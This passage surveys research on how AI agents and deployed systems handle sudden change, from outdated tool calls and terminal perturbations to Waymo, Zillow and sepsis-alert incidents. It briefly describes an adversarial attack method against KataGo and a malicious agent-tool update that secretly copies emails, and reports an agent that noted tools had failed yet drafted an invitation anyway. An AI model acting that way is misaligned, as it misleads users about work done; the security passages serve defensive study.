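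On a single unchanging task, agents did 15 points better with detailed logs than with general lessons, so a developer who tested only on that task would have chosen the logs. That lead disappeared when the agents had learned a different task first. Hu and colleagues used one model and ran each condition only twice, so the exact figures are uncertain.

More experience made the calendar and task-list agents less careful. With complete documentation and detailed tool definitions, success after a change was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Novices succeeded about 95% of the time on the same kinds of change. Most of the drop therefore came with the first earlier task, much as two uses of the old procedure were enough to mislead the learner in the two-procedure example. When nothing changed, success stayed between 97% and 100%, so ordinary use would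 not reveal that the agent was becoming more brittle.

### Remedies and their costs

Xu and colleagues tested several remedies on agents that had outdated experience in their conversation. An agent with valid experience needed about three model calls (requests to the language model) per task.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
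|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | – | – |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | – | – |
| Documentation in the standing instructions | 54% | 3.5 | – | – |
| Documentation beside the request | 99% | 2.9 | – | – |
| Instruction beside the request to read the documentation | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Service returns the stored record after each change | 79% | 4.6 | – | – |
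| Instruction to read the record back and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped. A standing instruction to read the documentation first made things worse. Agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones. So by the final task they had already read the old documentation, which probably made them more confident in the old call.

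The same instruction worked almost perfectly when it came with the request, but it increased the text the model had to process by 40%, even when nothing had changed. It also depends on documentation that contains the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent searched as instructed, but success rose by only two points.

Of the remedies Xu and colleagues tested, only reading the record back helped substantially in both settings. It took more than twice as many model calls as a task with valid experience. The agent used some of those calls to correct the error, which it wouldn't need to do if nothing had changed.

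A service can make the check easier by returning the stored record after every change. This added no model calls when the agent's experience was valid (2.7 per task, compared with 2.9 without it). But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong record and did not correct it.

### Why histories written by researchers hide the problem

Studies of agent memory often give an agent a history that the researchers wrote, which is easier than having the agent produce one by doing the task. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods and found that agents succeeded after a change 88% of the time with a written history and 46% of the time when they had done the earlier task themselves. The written history contained a correct call, followed by a step that read the stored record back.

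Agents given a researcher's model example copied its check along with its call. After their first call, 84% read the record back, compared with 30% of agents that had done the earlier task themselves. A careful researcher's example can therefore teach the agent the habit that prevents the failure. With these examples, the gap between valid and out-of-date experience was 11 points instead of 54.

When Xu and colleagues removed the check from the written history, only 17% of agents read the record back, yet 58% succeeded, so at least two in five must have got the call right without checking. Agents seem to have copied calls from a written history less readily than calls they had made themselves, so even testing them with a history that contains no checks would understate the problem.

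The study used small, synthetic services, each change affected one detail, and no agent had more than ten earlier tasks. Real updates often change several things at once, and some of those changes produce errors that would alert the agent. All six models ran in the same minimal program, without the planning or checking steps that a commercial agent might have, and none is a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The size of the effect could be very different in other settings, but its direction is more certain because it was the same for every type of change in the table above and for nearly every model.

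### When the old tools return errors

Many of these failures might disappear if the service rejected unknown fields, but Xu and colleagues did not test that. By contrast, Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested unannounced changes that made the old tools return failures. In 90-turn sessions, agents scheduled meetings using three groups of tools for finding a free time. All 15 tools took the same inputs and looked equally suitable, but only one group worked at any time. The working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65.

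Ye copied each session at turns 40 and 65. In one copy, an earlier group started working again, in another, a group that had never worked took over, and in a third, nothing changed. This produced nine schedules, with 16 runs of each.

Ye scored an agent's accuracy by taking the share of its time-finding calls that went to the working group after each change point and multiplying these shares together. An agent can complete every task and still score low. For example, an agent that calls one tool from every group on every turn always reaches a working tool, but only a third of its calls go to the right group. After three change points, its accuracy is (1/3)³, or about 0.04.

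| Model | Accuracy | Tasks completed | Accuracy with the adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 92% | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 73% | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 88% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 59% | 0.32 |

The completion figures are averages over the nine schedules. GPT-5.5 scored poorly because it kept calling other groups alongside the working one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher but completed fewer tasks, because it often settled on one group early and stayed with it. In one run, it wrote "All failed" in its reasoning at turn 41, then took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the invitation anyway. It did much the same for the next 24 turns.

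Within 90 turns, the latest change explains the agents' behaviour better than the sequence of changes before it. Ye compared sessions in which group B started working again after group A with sessions in which it did so after group C, and each model's share of calls to B differed by at most 0.06. Whether a group had worked before mattered more than which group it followed. GPT-5.5 sent about half its calls to a group it had seen working, but only a quarter to one it had not.

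Ye's comparison sessions, in which nothing changed, show an adaptation gap, but they don't compare an experienced agent with one that has no history. A smaller replication with another agent program comes closer to that comparison. At the start of a session, when GPT-5.5 had no history, it sent 82% of its calls to the group of tools that worked. After a group that had never worked before became the working one, GPT-5.5 sent it 39% of its calls. The replication had only four runs, and the agent may have preferred the first group's tool names.

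The adaptive prompt told agents to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded, to switch groups as soon as one failed, and not to mix groups. It raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86. Much of this rise follows from Ye's definition of accuracy, under which mixing groups lowers the score. GPT-5.5 was already completing most of its tasks, so the main benefit was fewer wasted calls. The share of turns in which it never called a working tool when a new group took over also fell, from 18% to zero. For MiMo-V2.5, that share rose from 34% to 44%.

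The prompt's rule suits tools that either always work or always fail. If a good tool failed at random one time in 20, an agent following the rule would abandon it after the first failure.

Better error messages did not help much either. Ye replaced the bare failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. On one schedule, GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 0.06 to 0.05 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.36 to 0.34. The new message was tested in only five runs for GPT-5.5 and four for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, some agents don't look for another tool even when an error gives them a reason to.

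### Saved skills on a new version of GitLab

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested agents' stored experience on a real software update. Agents carried out 180 tasks on version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and saved what they learned. They then attempted the same tasks on version 18, which has different page layouts and underlying code, but they were not allowed to update their memories.

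| Memory system | Tasks completed on version 18, fresh start | Tasks completed on version 18 with memory from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |

Agents that started fresh did better on version 18 than on version 15, so version 18 was no harder in itself. The old memories often contained details, such as a button's identifier, that no longer matched the page. Agents that started fresh could also build new memories as they worked, so some of the gap may come from the other agents' lack of new experience rather than from harmful old experience.

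SKILL.nb, the researchers' own system, saves an aim and plain-language instructions for each step of a procedure, and adds code once enough successful runs support it. It checks the state of the page before and after each step. If the code no longer passes these checks, the agent follows the instructions, and if those fail too, it works from the aim alone. In a separate test on 258 harder tasks, removing the checks lowered success from 38.4% to 32.6%. It also increased the share of working procedures that later updates broke, from 3.3% to 18.6%.

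Such a check would have helped the calendar agent only if it inspected the stored event, because a check for the service's acknowledgement would have passed every time. The checks made SKILL.nb's old memory harmless on version 18 but not useful, since agents without it completed almost as many tasks.

### Deciding what to keep

Storing its own mistakes can also make an agent perform worse, even when nothing around it changes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* traces this to experience-following. When an agent reuses a bad record, it tends to repeat the error and then saves the result as a new record. An agent that answered questions about hospital records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of 100 correct examples, and 13.0% when it also stored everything it did. Storing only correct results raised its accuracy to 38.9%. Deleting stored records that had repeatedly led to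 poor results raised it further, to 42.7%.

This kind of deletion requires a reliable judge of which results are good. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% for an agent that classified network attacks. A silent change would make judging even harder, because the acknowledgements would make outdated records look successful.

Choosing the most relevant memories doesn't solve the problem, because an outdated memory can still closely match the request (*PACMI*, 2026). *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. If the user then asks for a commuting plan, the old remark about cycling is highly relevant but no longer a good guide, even though the user never said they had stopped cycling.

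Chao and colleagues built 400 such cases and asked three questions about each. For the cyclist, they asked directly whether the user still cycles to work, requested a bicycle maintenance plan as if nothing had happened, and requested a commuting plan without mentioning either fact. The best model they tested in spring 2026 answered 55.2% of all questions correctly. Models often found the later remark but didn't act on it, much as the calendar agents had the current tool definition but didn't follow it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes linking each stored lesson to the evidence behind it, so that an agent can reconsider it during a task.

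STALE measures whether assistants revise old beliefs, but it doesn't compare them with assistants that never held those beliefs. Language models also generated its conversations by playing both the user and the assistant, so the tested assistants had not given the earlier advice themselves. If they rely on their own past work more than on a written history, as the calendar agents seemed to, they might do worse with real users than in the test.

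## Do the most capable agents adapt best?

The calendar agents failed because of what they had done earlier in the same conversation. An agent can also have wrong expectations about a system it has never used, because it learned in training how computers usually behave. More capable models have learned more about this usual behavior, which could help them recognize an exception or make them quicker to assume there isn't one.

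*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that type commands in a terminal to process files, install software or run servers. The paper's program, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), changes the computer the agent works on but keeps the task the same.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Suppose an agent completes a task by saving its results in the /workspace directory. The instructions didn't mention that it could write there, but it correctly assumed it could. AGNI then makes the directory read-only. The old commands now fail, but an agent can still complete the task if it first restores write access.

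To find such assumptions, AGNI has GPT-5.5 attempt each task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, GPT-5.5 also analyses the attempts and lists what they relied on, such as which files exist, which tools work and what the agent may do. It then proposes changes that would each break one assumption, builds the changed computer and writes a solution for it. AGNI keeps a change only if it passes these checks:

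- The new solution succeeds and the original one fails.
- GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight fresh attempts, without being told about the change.
- Every successful attempt deals with the change, and no attempt cheats.

Without these checks, a change might make no difference to the agent or make the task impossible. The agent's instructions and the test of success stay the same.

GPT-5.5's own scores are hard to interpret because it does all this work. AGNI targets GPT-5.5's assumptions, which should lower those scores, but it also discards every change that GPT-5.5 never overcomes, which should raise them. The changes are at least relevant to other models, which used the affected part of the computer in more than 90% of their runs.

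### Which models lost the most

Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each version of 140 tasks. The last column below shows success on the changed tasks divided by success on the original ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) measures robustness with the same ratio, capped at 1.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap (points) | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
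| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 63% |

GPT-5.4-mini was ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points behind them on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B went from seven points ahead of Grok-4.20 to six points behind.

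These reversals are the exception. Average success also fell on two other sets of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. On the first, the seven models ranked in the same order before and after the changes. On the second, GPT-5.4-mini dropped from second to fourth, and the order was otherwise unchanged. In all three sets, the four models that did best on the original tasks kept at least 60% of their original success rate, while the other three kept less than half. Success on the original tasks therefore separates strong adapters from weak ones fairly well, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar models will adapt better.

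More reasoning before each step often helped. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. But Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the largest share of its success with no extended reasoning.

None of this shows harm from an agent's own past experience, because every attempt started afresh, without the agent having done the original task first. The gap reflects general expectations from training, such as that a directory is writable, which are usually correct. Some of the gap may also come from the extra steps a changed task requires.

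*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) reports an older experiment that did give agents a history. It trained small agents with eleven exploration methods and then changed their simulated world. In one test, a yellow key opened a door for the first 5 million steps, and after that only a blue key did. An agent's performance before the change barely predicted its performance afterwards. In another test, which lengthened a walking robot's thigh, the two were somewhat related. In a third, deadly lava became safe to cross, which opened a shorter route, but some agents never found it. They missed an improvement in something they had learned to avoid, as a bandit learner can.

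### From noticing a change to acting on it

To find out where agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' runs on the changed tasks. An agent counted as recognizing the change if it treated some result as unexpected. It counted as diagnosing the change if it identified the cause well enough to fix it, and as revising its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle.

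| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed that something was wrong equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to work out what. It repeated a failed approach in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning, which may explain some of the difference, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without it and repeated failed approaches in only 17% of runs.

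Ordinary skill also matters. When Grok-4.20 diagnosed the problem and got past it, it still completed only 64% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 96%.

A strong model can also notice a problem and then explain it away. One task was to count the log lines containing each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI had stored the logs in a different text encoding, so a normal search found nothing and gave no error. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, examined the raw file and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search, concluded that the words weren't there and reported zeros.

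Singh and colleagues also tried stating the exact change in the task instructions, without any advice on what to do about it. They measured the share of the gap that this recovered:

(*P*_told − *P*_changed) / (*P*_original − *P*_changed),

where each *P* is a success rate. An agent that falls from 80% to 50%, and reaches 71% when it knows about the change, recovers 70% of the gap. The average was 71.7%, and every model recovered between 59% and 82%. Like the calendar agents, these agents seem to benefit from learning exactly what has changed, at the moment they need to know.

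### When training widens the gap

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers a model tries, so it might also make an agent less adaptable. Singh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on terminal tasks. They used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap (points) | Share of success kept |
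|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half changed tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| The same, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training raised success in both settings but widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The model kept about a fifth of its success both before and after training, so the wider gap doesn't mean that training made it more brittle. When the share kept stays the same, the gap grows as the model improves. With ECHO, the share kept nearly doubled even though the gap also widened.

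GRPO looks worse when measured by failure rates. Training removed about a third of the model's failures on the original tasks but only 4% of its failures on the changed ones. So the training did little for adaptation, and anyone who judged it by the original tasks would have overestimated the benefit. But it didn't measurably harm adaptation, since success on the changed tasks rose. For a developer choosing an agent for a changing environment, that success rate matters more than the gap between original and changed tasks.

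Training on changed computers helped far more. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones raised success on new changed tasks from 11.1% to 27.6% and barely lowered it on the original ones. Success rose again when the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

Rewarding these labels directly worked less well. One reward scheme taught the model to follow failures with diagnosis or revision more often (88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%), but its success on the changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

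AGNI produced both the training changes and the test changes, so the model may have partly learned what kinds of change to expect. On changed tasks from a different source, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model also improved, from 24.6% to 35.5% on the main set of changed tasks.

### Tools that change over several versions

AGNI makes a single change, chosen to break a particular strategy, whereas real software changes step by step and most updates aren't designed to break anyone's assumptions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Across 515 servers, the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

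They then had a language model update 123 servers up to five times and tested 12 models on 201 tasks. A second language model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. These were still the top three models, but they were no longer almost level. The weakest models barely changed. Qwen3.5-9B went from 3.38 to 3.41, but this isn't evidence that it adapted well, because it had little success to lose.

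The agents saw the current tool descriptions and had no history with the old ones, so outdated habits can't explain these losses. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it entered the cities and got every train between them. The updated description referred it to another tool for looking up station codes. The agent looked up the codes but then searched only one station in each city, so it missed the other trains. It failed even though it followed the new definition, unlike the calendar agents, which ignored theirs.

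Adding tools hurt performance the most, and removing them hurt it little. Liu and colleagues also tested older versions of 50 real servers, and all three leading models did worse on these than on the current versions. Moving from a current version to an older one is the reverse of an update, and the drop may partly reflect a mismatch between the tasks and any version other than the one the researchers wrote them for, rather than difficulty with updates.

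Some updates make an agent's work easier. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, present ProEvolve, which generates linked versions of a simulated online shop. They first added new capabilities, then shortcuts to information, and finally removed some tools. The table gives the share of steps that agents completed in each version:

| Model | Original | Capabilities added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
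|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Qwen3-235B went from first to last. GPT-5 gained the most from the shortcuts, but after the removals it made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 originally, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. ProEvolve generates new tasks for each version, so these differences may come from the tasks as well as the change.

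Changes that affect only appearance seem to matter much less. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), cosmetic changes to the screen lowered GPT-5's success rate from 57.6% to 56.1% and Claude's from 70.2% to 67.5%.

### Newer models

Singh and colleagues tested no Claude models and nothing from OpenAI after GPT-5.5. Newer models are much better at learning unfamiliar rules. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests.

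GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably do better than GPT-5.5 on AGNI's changed tasks. But an agent has few expectations about an unfamiliar game, whereas AGNI tests whether it can give up expectations that are usually right. In AdaExploreBench, GPT-6 Sol still did worse after the hidden rule changed. Wang and colleagues report that the four models with the highest overall scores were also the best at identifying what had changed, in the same order. Some of this agreement is expected, because the overall score includes decisions made after the change.

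In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between capability and robustness in ten recent models. They removed information from an agent's request, procedures, context or tool descriptions, or added irrelevant or false information. On one set of professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8%. On a set of tool-use tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12.6% and Claude Opus 5 lost 11.6%.

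The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. But across all ten models, the link between capability and loss was weak enough to be due to chance, and a model's rank on one set of tasks barely predicted its rank on the other. Each set had only 25 tasks, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the largest share of its success on AGNI's main set. It also had the highest score on the unaltered professional tasks, but it lost 46.6% of that score once the tasks were altered, more than any other model.

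## What happened to deployed systems when conditions changed suddenly?

Unlike a controlled test, a real incident usually happens once, with no novice facing the same conditions for comparison. Filings and studies can therefore show what failed and how soon people noticed, but they are much weaker evidence of whether experience made the failure worse.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

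On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the road.

The cars' rule for dark traffic lights was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that the replies were delayed.

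A small outage gives little warning that a queue can fail like this, because waiting times hardly rise until requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute. If an outage produces eight a minute, nearly every car gets a quick answer. If a larger outage produces 15, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour.

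According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the company's cars coped with the early stages of San Francisco's December blackout, but that remote checks piled up as it continued into the evening. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Some cars also blocked one another, which Stanford CIS suggests may be hard to resolve if remote workers treat each car as independent.

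People on the street quickly noticed the stalled cars but couldn't do much about them. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least three. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

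Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the power cut looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. That seems mostly right, although the software's requests for help were half of the problem. If experience did harm here, it was probably Waymo's experience as a company, because the rule that cars request confirmation had worked well in small outages and Waymo kept it as the fleet grew. After the power cut, Waymo began sending the cars information about outages so that they would make fewer requests.

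This resembles a competency trap, but nobody outside Waymo knows whether the good results discouraged it from testing an alternative or whether it hadn't planned for an outage this large. A newer company with 50 cars would have caused less trouble, but only because its fleet was smaller. Its software would probably have asked for help more often than Waymo's.

### Closed freeway lanes and a repair that didn't last

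Waymo's trouble with freeways developed over seven months. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

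Waymo's safety committee met the day after the May events and restricted freeway driving. A June update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed the cars when they might be in one. According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates the gradual return of rides to late July.

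*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the incursions continued, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three of the cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. In late November it was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

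Waymo noticed the spring incidents within days, so the main difficulty came after detection. Either it diagnosed the incidents incompletely, or its repair didn't cover enough of the ways road crews close a lane. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing and diagnosing in Grok-4.20's runs on changed computers.

A closed lane is also not strictly a regime change. Each closure is abrupt but temporary, and closures are a normal part of freeway driving. The filing's second cause is more relevant to the question of experience, because a priority that usually keeps a car safe may have led it into a work zone. But the filing doesn't specify whether the priority came from training data or from a rule that engineers wrote, and a car without it might have been worse at avoiding the other hazards. Waymo could test this by replaying the closures in simulation with older and newer versions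 of its software.

Two other recalls show that such failures can happen without a change in the rules. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Neither the law nor the buses had changed. The other recall involved a car that had the relevant information but took the wrong action. In April 2026 the empty car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

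### Why 270 million good miles don't settle the matter

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that the company's long record is an advantage it can use to guide its future. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

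These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer than people in ordinary city driving, but poor evidence about how they handle abrupt change. This is partly because the human benchmark excludes freeways and the crash data leave out incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance or entering a work zone and getting out again.

An average over so many miles also hides rare bad days. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles amounts to about 182 crashes. If a single night had added 20 more, the rate would have risen to about 0.74, and Waymo could still have reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles.

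Eleven closed-lane incidents in six weeks don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Human drivers enter work zones too, and none of these reports compares how often each does so.

### Zillow: a wrong forecast multiplied by a business decision

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 to repair lightly and resell. It based each offer on a forecast of what the home would sell for some months later, using its large store of data on past sales and listings. In early 2021 prices rose faster than Zillow had predicted, so it sold homes for more than expected. Price growth slowed that summer, and Zillow found that it had paid more for many homes than it could expect to resell them for.

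In a letter to shareholders on 2 November 2021, Zillow reported a $304 million write-down for the third quarter and announced that it would close its home-buying programme. Chief executive Rich Barton said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated. Zillow's margin on the homes it sold was nearly 6% in the second quarter, and it expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

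Zillow's total loss depended on how many homes it chose to buy as well as on its forecast errors. If it overpaid by 5% for homes worth $400,000, it would lose $20,000 on each, or $60 million on 3,000 homes and $200 million on 10,000. Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, just as its forecasts were going wrong. Part of the overpayment may also have been deliberate. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers, anxious to catch up with the rival firm Opendoor, had raised offers to win more sellers and limited how far staff could override the algorithm's prices.

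Zillow noticed the change within a few months, about as fast as its business allowed. It resold homes several months after buying them, so it had to wait that long for feedback on each purchase, and it was buying at a record rate in the meantime.

A less experienced system would probably not have done better. A model trained only on the boom of early 2021 would have predicted that prices would keep rising fast. Opendoor had been buying homes since 2014 and stayed in business through 2021, so the more experienced firm did better that time. But it lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had risen sharply.

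Zillow's managers are more likely than the model to have been harmed by experience. The spring's profits came partly from an unexpected rise in prices, but the managers may have taken them as proof that the programme was ready to grow. This situation fits Levitt and March's concept of superstitious learning well. But the managers also had an ordinary strategic reason to expand, because they thought home-buying would become profitable only at a large scale.

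### Hospital alerts and electricity demand in early 2020

The first months of COVID-19 changed conditions for thousands of models at once. One was a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the medical software company Epic. Epic had developed it using about 405,000 patient records from 2013 to 2015. COVID-19 causes fever and rapid breathing, which are also signs of sepsis.

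A 2021 study in JAMA Network Open, led by Andrew Wong, compared sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals in the three weeks before and after their first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Staff at the University of Michigan's hospital noticed the increase in alerts and switched the alert system off in April 2020.

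The study counted alerts but did not check how many were correct. Some of the extra alerts were probably justified, because hospitals had postponed routine operations, which left patients who were sicker on average, and because COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. A novice model trained only on the new patients was not an alternative, since it would have had hardly any cases to learn from.

Electricity forecasting shows more clearly which parts of old experience stayed useful. Standard models predict demand from the calendar and the weather, and they failed when France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020 and businesses closed. David Obst, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude adapted these models by keeping the relationships learned from earlier years, such as how demand varies with temperature, and continually adjusting the weight of each one as new data arrived. This reduced the errors significantly.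 The learned relationships were still useful, and the standard models failed because their weights were fixed.

### Go programs and opponents who look for weaknesses

KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player, learned mainly by playing against itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The rules of Go stayed the same, but the attacker eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

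The attacker won by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then surrounding the ring, not by being good at Go in general. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and in 2023 beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

Self-play rarely produced such rings, so KataGo had little practice with them. Nothing suggests that more training widened this gap in its experience, and a weaker version of KataGo would have lost to far more opponents.

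The case matters for security because an attacker can choose the conditions. If a program misjudges one kind of position that occurs in one ordinary game in a million, its results against ordinary opponents will hardly suffer, and testers may never see the weakness. But an attacker who can bring about that position will win nearly every game. Testers therefore can't estimate the failure rate under attack from the failure rate in normal use. The weakness in this case was also hard to remove. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including further training against the attacks, and newly trained attackers still beat all of them.

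### When somebody changes an agent's tool on purpose

The tools that language-model agents rely on can also suddenly become harmful. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported a malicious update to postmark-mcp, a program that lets agents send email. Fifteen earlier versions had worked normally, but this one secretly sent a copy of every message to an outside address. The intended recipients still got their emails, so each call looked successful.

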